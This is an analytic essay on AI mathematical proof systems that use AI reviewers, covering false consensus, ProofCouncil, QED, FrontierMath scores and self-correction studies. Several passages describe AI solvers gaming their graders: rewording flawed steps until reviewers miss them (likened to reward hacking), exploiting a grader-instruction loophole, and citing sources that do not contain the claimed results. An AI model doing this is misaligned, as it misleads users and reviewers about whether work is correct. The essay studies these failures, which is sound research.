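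A flaw can get past reviewers through repeated attempts, even if the writer isn't trying to deceive anyone. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If the writer rewords the flawed step after every rejection, and each new wording has a separate 0.8% chance of passing, the probability that some version passes is 15% within 20 rounds and 55% within 100. These numbers are invented, and a real loop could do better or worse. Reviewers that remember the flaw may look for it in the next draft, but the writer can also learn from their objections which wordings to avoid.

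Adding rounds to a loop is therefore different from adding independent reviews of a fixed text, each of which is another chance to catch a visible flaw. In a loop, the writer revises between reviews, which can turn a visible flaw into an invisible one, and the revisions may drift toward whatever blind spot the reviewers share.

The arguments this process produces can also be hard for people to untangle, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. They cite *The Shape of Math To Come*, in which Kontorovich (2025) imagines an AI that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. Kontorovich would not rely on it, because finding the flawed paper means checking all 100, and a subtle error might still slip past. Published papers contain errors too, but Kontorovich points out that readers have ways to judge a human author, such as how carefully the paper treats unusual cases. A draft that has been through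 many rounds of objections may look careful in the places readers check. It will also be neatly typeset, and the Google team noticed early on that mathematicians tend to associate that with rigor.

Zheng and colleagues describe false consensus as "relatively rare" but give no rate. Measuring the rate would require experts to check a sample of approved reports, because the AI reviewers no longer detect these errors. The system produced proofs of two conjectures by Gergely Bérczi, an early user, about certain sequences of coefficients. An AI reviewer had approved at least one of the proofs, but people were still checking both in detail when Google described the case.

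### Drafts that get worse with every round

Non-termination, in which the reviewers keep rejecting and the writer keeps revising, is easier to notice. Over many rounds, the reasoning often fills up with hallucinations. Zheng and colleagues mention that people call this a "death spiral". Their system has several safeguards, but the models still disagree frequently. Early users learned to recognize a workstream in this state and to trust its output less.

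Tests without human help give some idea of how often the system gets stuck. The developers set a 24-hour time limit for problems of their own. Most attempts finished well before the limit, but on hard problems the system occasionally ran past it, especially when it had trouble producing a clean solution.

Escalation ends the loop without deciding whether the proof is correct. An unfinished workstream may contain a hopeless argument, or a sound one that a reviewer misunderstood, and either way the user gets a warning that the report may have unresolved issues. Escalation also can't help when every reviewer approves a flawed proof, because nothing is escalated in that case.

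### Earlier trouble with olympiad problems

Similar failures had already appeared in systems for competition mathematics. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, which the Google team cites, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied pipelines in which one copy of a model solves a problem and another grades the solution. They describe a "cognitive well", where repeated refinement ends in a wrong solution that the grader considers basically correct, mistaking its fatal flaws for minor slips. This is the same failure as false consensus. In a "cognitive plateau", the grader keeps finding flaws, the solver can't fix them all, and the grade hardly moves. This resembles non-termination, except that the drafts don't necessarily get worse.

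The worst figures come from a 2025 pipeline by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, in which a solver and a grader exchange drafts and criticism for around 20 rounds. On 28 of 30 hard olympiad-style problems, the pipeline's own grader gave a solution full marks in five separate calls. An outside grader that could compare these solutions with a human one judged most of them completely wrong. Human experts put the pipeline's accuracy at 24%. Five approvals in a row were therefore almost no evidence that a solution was correct, since nearly every problem ended with a solution that had them.

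Some of this is due to a loophole in the grader's instructions, not gradual disguise. Dang and colleagues found that the solver was exploiting it. When they ran the pipeline themselves, its grader passed one text five times in a row even though the text contained the sentence "I have not found a complete solution." The text then presented two partial results as rigorously proved. Presumably the grader checked those results but didn't check whether they answered the question. Better instructions might close the loophole, so the 28 out of 30 is a poor guide to how often revision hides a real flaw.

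Dang and colleagues suspect that the remaining cases arise from the exchange itself, as the solver revises its text in response to the grader's comments until a grader with limited computing power can't find anything wrong with it. They compare this to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing what the measure is meant to capture. The same pressure can arise without training, since the solver only has to keep answering the grader's comments.

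Their remedy is to turn the doubtful step into a separate conjecture. The pipeline also writes down the opposite statement and gives each to a solver that hasn't seen the original argument. In the cancellation example, the two statements would be that a − b is never zero and that it can be zero. Taking a = b = 3 proves the second, so the writer can no longer call that case immediate.

The conjectures helped considerably. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full pipeline scored 55% on the 30 problems. The same kind of loop without the conjectures scored 34.3%, although it could use as much computation on every problem as the full pipeline had spent on its hardest one. On one problem, the loop without conjectures gave 6 points out of 7 to a completely wrong solution and then got no further, while the full pipeline reached a correct one. More rounds did not replace a different kind of check. But a proved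 conjecture also gives the solver a new lemma, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from avoiding false acceptances.

Dang and colleagues also found that the best grader for a loop is not necessarily the one that agrees most with human markers. Their strict grader accepted 17% of the solutions that human markers considered flawed and rejected 26% of the good ones. A second version, which could see three earlier attempts at the problem, accepted 27% of the flawed solutions and rejected only 9% of the good ones. The second version agreed more with the human markers, but the pipeline did better with the strict one. A false acceptance can end the search with a wrong answer, while a false rejection only sends the solver back for another round.

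This works because their pipeline has a fixed budget and returns its best solution when that runs out. In a system where every reviewer must approve, stricter reviewers would probably reduce false consensus but also make the process more likely to never finish.

### A benchmark score of 48%, since overtaken by corrections

Despite these shortcomings, the co-mathematician is much better at hard mathematics than its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The research group Epoch AI tested it on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that can take specialists days. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved nine (19%). Its score was the highest of any system up to then, and it solved three problems that no earlier system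 had.

The two scores come from different conditions. The standard rules, given in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, limit a model to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and require it to answer soon after 660,000. The co-mathematician had no such limit, could work for up to 48 hours and used its own tools, including literature search. Extra attempts alone can raise a score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, but eight across both.

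It is therefore unclear how much the reviewers contributed. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel workstreams, the compulsory reviews and the tools together. They also describe three successes from a separate test on 100 research problems of their own. In one, the system translated a tiling question into a logic puzzle that existing software could solve. In another, it found the exact statement of a theorem in the literature. They credit the reviewers only in the third, a combinatorics problem, where the reviewers' spot checks exposed several logical errors that the system then corrected.

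FrontierMath also grades only final answers, so a system can get full credit for a correct number reached through a faulty argument. The score doesn't show how many of the 25 failures the AI reviewers had approved. The result is good evidence that the whole system solves more problems, but it gives little information about how often the reviewers are wrong.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores. The corrected version came out on June 12, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

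The 48% score is from the old version, so it can't be compared directly with scores on the new one. The co-mathematician's lead over its base model is probably more reliable, since bad problems would have affected both. The corrections also show AI review working well. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, but the AI-assisted review still found many errors, which gave people something specific to check.

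### The gap that Lackenby filled

An AI reviewer's objection also helped answer a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. The answer appears in *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation* (Lackenby, 2026).

A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the eight symmetries of a square. Mathematicians often describe a group by a presentation, which lists a few basic operations, called generators, and some relations between them. For the square, let s be a quarter turn and t a reflection. Four quarter turns change nothing, so s⁴ = 1, and reflecting twice changes nothing, so t² = 1. Reflecting, turning and reflecting back is the same as turning in the opposite direction, so t⁻¹st = s⁻¹. These three relations determine the group. If any one of them is removed, the group they describe becomes infinite. A presentation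 with this property is called just finite.

Not every presentation is just finite. The last relation could also be written t⁻¹st = s³, because three quarter turns one way are the same as one quarter turn the other way. The three relations still describe the symmetries of the square, but leaving out s⁴ = 1 now gives a finite group with 16 elements. The mathematician Yiftach Barnea asked whether every finite group has at least one just finite presentation.

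According to Zheng and colleagues, Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, typed the problem into the co-mathematician, which set one workstream to look for a proof and another for a disproof. It first gave him a proof labeled as wrong because one of its reviewers had found a flaw. Lackenby still thought the strategy was very clever, and when he read the reviewer's criticism, he realized he knew how to fill the gap.

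The proof starts from a presentation of a group G with no superfluous relations. Take one relation, r = 1, where r stands for some combination of the generators. The proof adds a new generator b and replaces r = 1 with two relations:

r⁻¹br = b² and b⁻¹rb = r²

Together the two relations force both r and b to be 1, by an argument that goes back to B. H. Neumann. The second relation turns r⁻¹b⁻¹rb into r⁻¹r², which is r. The first turns the same expression into b⁻²b, which is b⁻¹. So r = b⁻¹, and r and b can be multiplied in either order. The first relation then reduces to b = b², so b = 1 and r = 1. The new presentation therefore still describes G.

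It remains to show that leaving out either of the new relations makes the group infinite. Without the first, the second still holds when r = 1, whatever b is, so the powers of b need never repeat. The argument is harder when the second is left out. Let H be the group that the original presentation describes without r = 1. The group in question is then H joined to another group, which contains b, with the powers of r as their common part. By a theorem about such combinations, the result is infinite if the common part is smaller than each of the two groups.

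It always is in the group containing b, but it might not be in H, and the AI's proof had no argument for the case where every element of H is a power of r. Lackenby handles this case in a few lines. H would then be cyclic, meaning a single element generates it, and so would G, because G is H with the extra condition r = 1. The paper separately writes out a different kind of just finite presentation for cyclic groups, so the proof can assume from the start that G is not cyclic.

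According to Zheng and colleagues, the workstream had used a computer search to find presentations that aren't just finite, and was about to finish with a sharper conjecture when a reviewer noticed a method that might prove the original statement. The workstream switched to that method. After Lackenby filled the gap by supplying the missing case, the system confirmed the repair and wrote it up. Lackenby then generalized the result and sent the paper back for a last AI review, which found two minor issues. He also thanks a referee, who saw that the same argument works for further classes of groups.

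The objection was useful because it was about a specific case and was still attached to the proof when Lackenby read it. If the writer had reworded that step until every reviewer approved, Lackenby would have received a finished report that didn't show where the difficulty was. Supplying the missing argument also required someone who knew the subject, and Lackenby thinks the system works best for users who know the area.

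## ProofCouncil, QED and the value of a reviewer who has not seen earlier drafts

In Google's co-mathematician, the same reviewers read every version of a report. Before ProofCouncil, a system built mainly at ETH Zurich, accepts a proof, it brings in a reviewer that has seen none of the earlier drafts or reviews. Human experts have graded ProofCouncil's proofs without knowing which system wrote them, so its reviewers' judgments can be checked against an outside standard.

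### Ten unpublished problems and thirty referees

The experts did this for First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on questions from their own research whose answers they have not yet published. *First Proof* (2026) introduced the first round in February, with ten problems and no formal grading. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten. But some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and the organizers couldn't always tell how much people had helped. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, for example, describes a back-and-forth between the company's model and ChatGPT for verification and formatting. For some problems, people then picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI called the effort "a fast sprint" and acknowledged that it was not a properly controlled evaluation.

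*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter second round. The organizers ran four AI systems themselves and gave each one 24 hours and a single attempt at ten new problems. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. In June 2026, thirty experts met at Harvard for two days to referee the 39 solutions, with two or three referees for each. They could rate a solution as essentially flawless, recommend minor or major revisions, or reject it.

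The organizers gave the referees a useful test for telling minor revisions from major ones. If a solution had a mathematical gap, the revisions were minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could repair it without anyone needing to review the repair. A passing grade meant minor revisions or better, so a solution that passed needed no further checking.

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, prompted once per problem, produced five, as did a system from UCLA. Princeton's Momus, which uses Dang and colleagues' method of turning doubtful steps into separate conjectures, produced one. Momus used a different base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its developers reported technical faults during the run.

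The referees often found that proofs covered routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest ones, sometimes citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had posed the problem. That paper doesn't contain the theorem. On problem 5, ChatGPT cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which hid the main difficulty. A reviewer that doesn't look up the sources could easily miss both errors.

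The referees sometimes disagreed with each other too. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses their reports to test AI graders. It excludes every solution on which the referees disagreed, along with those from one especially error-prone system, which leaves 16 of the 39 solutions.

### How ProofCouncil decides that a proof is finished

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a review loop with an author and a reviewer, both GPT-5.5 Pro in the second round. The author maintains a proof, a bibliography and a file of research notes with ideas and failed attempts. In each round, the reviewer reads these files, points out gaps and errors, and decides whether the proof is complete and correct. The author can also question a "council" of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or ask another agent to run mathematical software. The council's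 members answer separately and give advice, but don't vote on the proof.

ProofCouncil's reviewer normally remembers earlier rounds, so it can check whether the author has dealt with its objections. But its verdict may then depend on those rounds as well as on the current draft. ProofCouncil therefore erases the reviewer's memory every three rounds. When a reviewer with memory accepts a proof, a fresh reviewer reads it too, and ProofCouncil accepts the proof only if both approve and the author has marked it as ready. The fresh reviewer still gets the author's research notes, so it has some access to the proof's history.

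The loop also stops when it runs out of rounds, time or money. In First Proof, ProofCouncil could then submit a solution even if its reviewers had rejected it.

### Seven acceptances on problem 10

Problem 10 asked for a proof that certain operator algebras, assembled from smaller ones according to a graph, have a property called proper proximality. The reviewer with memory accepted ProofCouncil's proof at seven iterations, and the fresh reviewer rejected it every time. Without the fresh reviewer, the loop could have ended at the first acceptance. The referees asked for major revisions to the version ProofCouncil submitted. They agreed with the overall approach, but one estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix everything.

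Memory plausibly explains the difference. A reviewer that has just asked for a missing argument may focus on whether the author added one, while a fresh reviewer has to check the whole proof. But the seven drafts don't compare the two reviewers fairly, because the fresh reviewer saw only drafts that the other had already accepted.

Suppose the reviewer with memory had read 40 drafts and accepted seven, or 17.5%. Even if memory made no difference, a fresh reviewer with the same acceptance rate would reject all seven about 26% of the time. If the first reviewer had accepted seven of only ten drafts, the chance would be about one in 4,600. Both calculations treat the seven readings as independent, but the drafts were versions of one proof, and a single persistent gap could explain every rejection. The case shows that a second reading was valuable, though it is weaker evidence that the second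 reader had to have no memory of earlier drafts.

### The missing proof in problem 8

Fresh reviewers are less useful when the model underestimates a gap. On problem 8, a reviewer accepted a solution that the human referees rejected.

Problem 8 is about symmetries that reverse an order. In three-dimensional space, for example, we can swap each line through the origin with the plane perpendicular to it. If a line lies in a plane, the swap turns the plane into a line that lies in the first line's perpendicular plane, so the order of containment is reversed. The problem starts with such a symmetry for a matroid, a structure that records which elements depend on which others, as vectors can. The question is whether the symmetry extends to a larger collection of geometric objects associated with the matroid, and the answer is yes.

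ProofCouncil's argument depended on a certain formula describing objects of the right kind. ProofCouncil presented this as a known fact and cited two sources, but one covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the fact is not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They spent a lot of time on it and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

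The reviewer had to notice that a proof was missing and judge how hard it would be to supply. A search for counterexamples would probably not have helped, because nothing in this part of the argument is known to be false.

Schmitt and colleagues investigated the mistake by giving GPT-5.5 Pro more information in stages. Given only the solution, the model partly identified the critical step as the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. With the human solution added, it changed its verdict to major revisions and noted that a substantial part was missing. With the referees' reports added as well, its review agreed with high confidence that the central claim was unproved and that the citations didn't support it.

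So the model partly noticed this flaw but mainly misjudged its severity. The second stage is the most informative because the human solution showed how much work the step takes. The last stage adds little, since the model may have been repeating what it had just read. A reviewer of an open problem has no human solution to compare with.

Misread problems are also hard for a reviewer that has not seen earlier drafts to catch. Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers and received feedback on 21. Five solutions were complete and two more were promising. No researcher reported that a claimed solution to the stated problem was false, but two outputs had solved easier versions of the problem. The reviewer shares the author's reading of the question, so it is unlikely to notice a misreading, and there is no reason to expect that erasing its memory would change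 how it reads the question.

### A rejection on problem 3 that may have been half right

ProofCouncil's reviewer rejected the solution to problem 3 at every stage, while all three referees recommended only minor revisions. Schmitt and colleagues count this as a failure of the reviewer, but the details of the problem suggest a more charitable explanation.

Suppose someone divides a dollar among several independent bets. Each bet returns its stake with probability p and otherwise returns nothing, so the average return is p dollars. For which values of p does every way of dividing the dollar give at least a probability p of getting back p dollars or more?

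The value 0.4 fails. With three equal bets, one win returns only 33 cents, so at least two have to win. The probability of that is 35.2%, less than 40%. The same division rules out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. Two equal bets rule out every p between 1/2 and 1, because both have to win and p² is less than p.

ProofCouncil's solution ruled out these ranges too. It also proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for p = 2/6, 2/7, 2/8 and so on, but it left most values below 1/3 undecided. The mathematicians who posed the problem also had only a partial answer. They could prove the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that proving it up to 1/3 might be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

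If the reviewer objected that the solution did not answer the whole question, it was right. The referees judged what the solution did prove, and found it correct and partly new. A reviewer that insists on a complete answer can keep a loop running forever if the writer can't find one. It may also reward the writer for claiming too much. The solutions from UCLA and ChatGPT tried to cover the whole range up to 1/3, but both relied on key lemmas that their cited sources don't contain, and the referees rejected both solutions.

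A GPT-5.5 Pro audit of ProofCouncil's logs on the researchers' open problems found that the system often kept patching one issue without getting closer to a full solution. Schmitt and colleagues suggest running several loops in parallel, which would let the system explore other strategies but cost much more. ProofCouncil already cost about $350 per problem in First Proof's second round, compared with about $12 for a single query to its base model.

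The reviewer's decision mattered more in the third round, in October 2026, because First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores, which made submitting nothing better than submitting a wrong proof. Referees scored each solution from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system Siege declined to submit solutions to five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Other systems solved all five that it skipped.

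ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems. But First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that it was using newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven by itself. The problems and scoring had also changed, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds. The improvement therefore can't be credited to a reviewer who had not seen earlier drafts.

### Same model, separate calls

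*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context contamination" for what happens when one model session writes a proof and then checks it. The session still contains the reasoning that produced the proof, which predisposes the model to accept its own argument. ProofCouncil's reviewer is influenced less directly, because it retains earlier drafts and its own objections but not all of the author's reasoning.

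In their earliest attempts, An and colleagues used separate calls to the same model for writing and checking. The reviewer no longer saw the writer's reasoning, but it still often missed subtle flaws. An and colleagues attribute this to reasoning tendencies that the two calls shared, which a fresh session can't remove.

QED, the open-source system they went on to build, gives the reviewer only the problem and the finished proof, and splits the review among several agents. One compares the proved statement with the original problem word by word, checks each citation against its source and examines the structure of the argument. If the proof passes, a second agent checks every step. The writer has to mark the difficult original steps and spell them out in full, and the reviewers look for hard steps it left unmarked. A third agent then reads the reports, but not the proof, and decides whether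 to accept the proof or start another round.

QED's citation check addresses the kind of mistake ProofCouncil's reviewer made on problem 8. The cited statement must appear in the source, and the proof must satisfy all of that statement's conditions. A citation that covers only a special case should fail, even if the reviewer thinks the missing argument would be easy. ProofCouncil's reviewer could search the web too, but QED makes comparing citations with their sources a separate, required task.

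In one configuration of QED, GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects that experts had proposed. The reviewers accepted 17 proofs, and the experts upheld all 17.

QED can use models from several companies, but this record comes from one model checking itself. That is evidence against the idea that a reliable reviewer must be a different model from the writer. The stricter checks may have compensated for the tendencies that the writer and reviewer share, or GPT-5.5 may be better than the models in the early attempts. An and colleagues tested some parts of the design by running QED without them on two probability problems. When the writer no longer had to mark its difficult steps, for instance, it proved the easier half of the result and only sketched the harder half. They didn't test what happens when the reviewer can see the writer's reasoning, so their evidence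 for context contamination is mainly their experience from developing the system.

Seventeen correct acceptances are also compatible with a fairly high error rate. If 16% of the proofs that QED accepts were flawed, 17 accepted proofs in a row would still all be correct about 5% of the time. The effective sample is probably smaller than 17, because QED fully solved only five of the 18 projects and several accepted proofs may come from the same project. Nobody knows how many of the 197 rejected candidates were correct.

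### One fatal defect against many approvals

When several reviewers read the same proof, a system also needs a rule for combining their verdicts. In Stellar Colosseum, built at Google Research (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), "a concrete fatal defect is sufficient to reject the proof", however many reviewers approve in general terms.

This prevents models with the right answer from being outvoted, as sometimes happened in the study of Colombian law. The final review links each defect to a section or claim, so the system can repair that part. If the defect undermines the whole strategy, the system goes back and looks for another.

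Like requiring unanimity, the rule lets one convincing false objection block a correct proof. The rule also depends on reviewers recognizing that a defect is fatal. On problem 8, GPT-5.5 Pro identified the weak point but rated it minor, so more reviewers that gave it the same rating would have let the proof through under either rule.

An objection can also be lost when reviews are combined. Stellar Colosseum starts with 16 reviews. Eight agents each read five of them, chosen at random, and write a combined review. Five more agents each read five of those eight, and a last agent reads all five results. Even if every agent keeps every objection it reads, an objection that only one of the original 16 reviewers made has about a 5% chance of being lost, mostly because none of the first eight agents may read that review. If two reviewers make the same objection, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

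Requiring a concrete defect also guards against rejections that have no mathematical content. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system that used three reviewers to check a wrong proof. The Gemini and GPT reviewers rejected it for mathematical reasons, but the call to the Claude reviewer failed with a technical error. The system recorded that error as a rejection too, so the stored result looked unanimous. If a single rejection is enough to block a proof, the same fault could block a correct one.

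Lin and colleagues report no direct comparison between their rule and majority voting. The closest evidence comes from 300 theorem-proving tasks, each taken from a paper in theoretical computer science. They ran Stellar Colosseum once with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 54% of the tasks, and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which solved 55%. Flash then reviewed each of Pro's proofs eight times. They submitted Pro's proof if Flash judged it correct at least five times, and Flash's proof otherwise. This raised the score to 71%, compared with 64.7% when Pro's internal verifier chose between the two proofs.

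The difference between the vote and the internal verifier is larger than it looks, because the choice between proofs mattered on only 137 tasks. Both proofs were correct on another 95 tasks, and neither was correct on the remaining 68. On the 137 tasks where the choice mattered, the vote picked the correct proof 118 times (86%) and the internal verifier 99 times (72%).

These figures don't show that voting is the better rule. The vote used reviews by a different model from the one that wrote the proof, while the internal verifier checked its own model's work, so the advantage may come from the change of reviewer rather than from voting. A wrong review also does less harm when choosing between two proofs than when certifying one. If Flash wrongly rejected Pro's proof, Flash's own proof might still be correct, and if neither proof was correct, the system submitted one anyway. The scores also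 come from an automated grader that had access to a reference proof. Its grades matched experts' grades more than 90% of the time on a separate set.

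## Experiments in which models review and revise solutions

On problems with known answers, unlike the research problems given to QED, researchers can count how many wrong solutions a round of review and revision fixes and how many correct ones it makes wrong. Whether another round helps depends mostly on those two rates.

### Where repeated revision leads

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each round of revision repairs a wrong solution with probability a = 0.3 and spoils a correct one with probability b = 0.05. If 40% of solutions are correct at the start, the first round preserves 38% and repairs another 18%, so 56% are now correct. The share rises to 66% after the second round and 73% after the third, and eventually levels off at a/(a + b), or about 86%. At that point, about 857 of every 1,000 solutions are correct, and each round repairs about 43 wrong solutions and spoils about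 43 correct ones.

The share of correct solutions has settled, but the process hasn't finished, because individual solutions keep changing. In every round, 86 of the 1,000 switch between correct and wrong, and a correct solution lasts 20 rounds on average before a revision makes it wrong.

In practice, repairs can alternate between two conflicting fixes. *Sage* (2026), a system that translates mathematics into Lean, addresses this by giving the model a log of its earlier attempts and the reasons they failed. Working without a record of earlier attempts may help a model review solutions, but it can lead a model revising them to repeat the same fixes.

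The limit doesn't depend on the initial share of correct solutions. If 95% had been correct at first, the same process would have lowered the share to 86%. The limit depends only on the ratio of a to b, so either halving b or doubling a would raise it to 92%. If revision never spoils a correct solution, the share tends to 100%, however rarely it repairs a wrong one.

### How well this fits real models

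Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit and tested it. Writing L for a/(a + b), the share of correct answers after t rounds is

L − (1 − a − b)ᵗ × (L − starting share).

In the invented example, the distance to the limit shrinks by 35% each round. Yang and colleagues estimated the two rates from a single round, then compared the predicted curve with the actual accuracy over five rounds. The two matched closely across eight models and eight sets of questions, including school mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Changing the initial accuracy didn't change the final accuracy. When an infallible check protected correct answers from revision, accuracy climbed to 100%.

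Other groups have described revision in the same way. *MarkovScale* (2026) treats repeated revision as a chain with two states, correct and wrong. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates and credits Liu and Meng with an independent version.

The model's weakness is that it gives every wrong solution the same chance of repair. Suppose that half the problems are easy and half are hard, and that 40% of the solutions to each kind are correct at the start. Suppose also that each round of revision repairs 60% of the wrong solutions to easy problems, repairs none to hard ones, and never spoils a correct one. The first round repairs 30% of all wrong solutions, but the second repairs only 17% of those left, because most of them are to hard problems. The share of correct solutions levels off at 70%, whereas the model, fitted to the first round, would predict 100%. The errors that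 remain are invisible flaws, which revision never fixes.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of the errors made by GPT-3.5, an old model, were slips in calculation, compared with 22% for a stronger model from DeepSeek, which more often set up the problem wrongly. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors by the third round of reflection. The DeepSeek model corrected 20% in the first round and hardly any after that. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be the kind that rereading doesn't fix.

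*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures to check the formula. In the first round of revising its solutions to school mathematics problems, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, repaired 42.3% of the wrong ones and spoiled 2.0% of the correct ones. If these rates had held, accuracy would have risen from 74% to about 94% after five rounds. It rose to 87.5%, a shortfall one would expect if the easy repairs came first.

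Most of Wu and colleagues' experiments are stress tests. In one, the reviewer saw the original problem, but the reviser received a subtly altered copy. For a problem about a bill charged by the 10-minute interval, the model correctly answered $75, but only four of eight reviews accepted this answer. The reviser's copy gave the interval as 17 minutes, so the reviser changed the answer to $40, which six of eight reviews accepted. When Wu and colleagues had every solution in this setting revised five times, accuracy fell from 70% to 11.6%.

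Revision can still reduce accuracy with a good reviewer if the model must revise solutions regardless of the reviewer's verdicts. On competition problems, one specialized reviewer passed 11% of wrong solutions and rejected 12% of correct ones, but five compulsory rounds of revision still reduced accuracy from 79.8% to 15.0%.

The limit can also be used to decide when to stop revising. In the first example, another round helps on average if a solution has less than an 86% chance of being correct, and hurts if it has more. Wu and colleagues based a stopping rule on this, using the reviewers' votes to estimate the chance. In the altered-problem test, the rule helped mainly by leaving correct solutions alone. It reached 72.2% after an average of 0.72 rounds, which is far better than 11.6% but hardly better than the 70% from not revising at all, and the difference from 70% could be due to chance.

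### What a better reviewer improves

A small experiment in September 2026 measured how the two rates depend on the reviewer. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. A reviewer without access to the answers then accepted or rejected each solution, and Flash-Lite revised each rejected solution once, using the reviewer's criticism.

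Tanveer used the same 100 solutions and changed only the reviewer. The reviewers included the model that wrote the solutions and gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open model from OpenAI. The weakest was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems itself.

| Reviewer | Wrong solutions rejected, of 48 | Correct solutions rejected, of 52 | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
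|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Writer's own model | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

As a reviewer, the model that wrote the solutions found the most errors, but largely because it rejected so many solutions, including 35% of the correct ones. Its reviews raised the score by six points, which could be due to chance. Reviews by gpt-oss-20b raised it by 12 points, which is almost certainly not due to chance, although the difference between the two reviewers' final scores could be. Llama's reviews doubled the cost without changing anything.

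Tanveer concludes that a more capable reviewer is better at choosing which solutions to reject, but not clearly better at getting them repaired. The first conclusion is well supported. As reviewer, the writer's own model rejected 17 correct solutions that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b rejected no correct solutions that the writer's model accepted. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When the writer changed its answer after a rejection, the new answer was right in 9 of 35 cases with its own model as reviewer and in 12 of 24 with gpt-oss-20b. With so few cases, this difference could just as well be real as due to chance. The experiment also can't separate a reviewer's ability from the advantage of being a different model from the writer.

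#### A correct 17 becomes a 7

One false objection concerned a problem about circles in a triangle. The writer counted 17 sets of three points not on a single line, each defining a different circle, and correctly answered 17. The reviewer, which was the same model, objected that some of the circles might be the same. It cited the nine-point circle, which passes through nine special points of a triangle, to argue that the number must be smaller. The writer accepted this plausible-sounding objection and changed its answer to 7.

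In another case, the same reviewer stated a formula for placing bishops on a chessboard but did not justify it. The formula gave 42, and the correct answer was 38.

When the same model, acting as reviewer, rejected 18 correct solutions, the writer repeated 15 of its answers and changed the other three to wrong ones. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers and still made the same nine repairs, accuracy would have dropped to 43%. A low rate of spoiled answers may therefore reflect a writer that rarely changes its answers rather than a reviewer that rarely rejects correct ones.

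Resisting objections does harm when the objections are right. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang (2026) compared two ways of organizing a group of models. In one, a dedicated reviewer sent advice to the model writing the solution. In the other, all the models discussed a shared draft and had to approve it together. The dedicated reviewer's warnings were right more often (86.1% versus 64.4%), but that arrangement solved fewer problems because correct criticism was less likely to change the next draft.

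When the writer's own model revised the answers, it repaired 19% of the wrong ones and spoiled 6% of the correct ones. If revision continued at those rates, accuracy would approach a limit of about 76%. With gpt-oss-20b, the repair rate was 25% and none of the 52 correct answers was spoiled, which gives a limit of 100%. But with a sample of 52, the true spoiling rate could be as high as about 5.6%, which would lower the limit to 82%. These limits are all extrapolated from a single round of revision.

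Tanveer calls the study a controlled pilot. Because of a provider's usage limits, the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. Even so, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were cut off and counted as acceptances, so it may be better at finding errors than the table suggests. All the problems had numerical answers, so the study gives little evidence of how the same reviewers would handle proofs.

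### Self-correction since 2023

A few years ago, the usual advice was not to ask a model to correct itself. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers without outside feedback. Every model they tested became less accurate. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% correct to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two.

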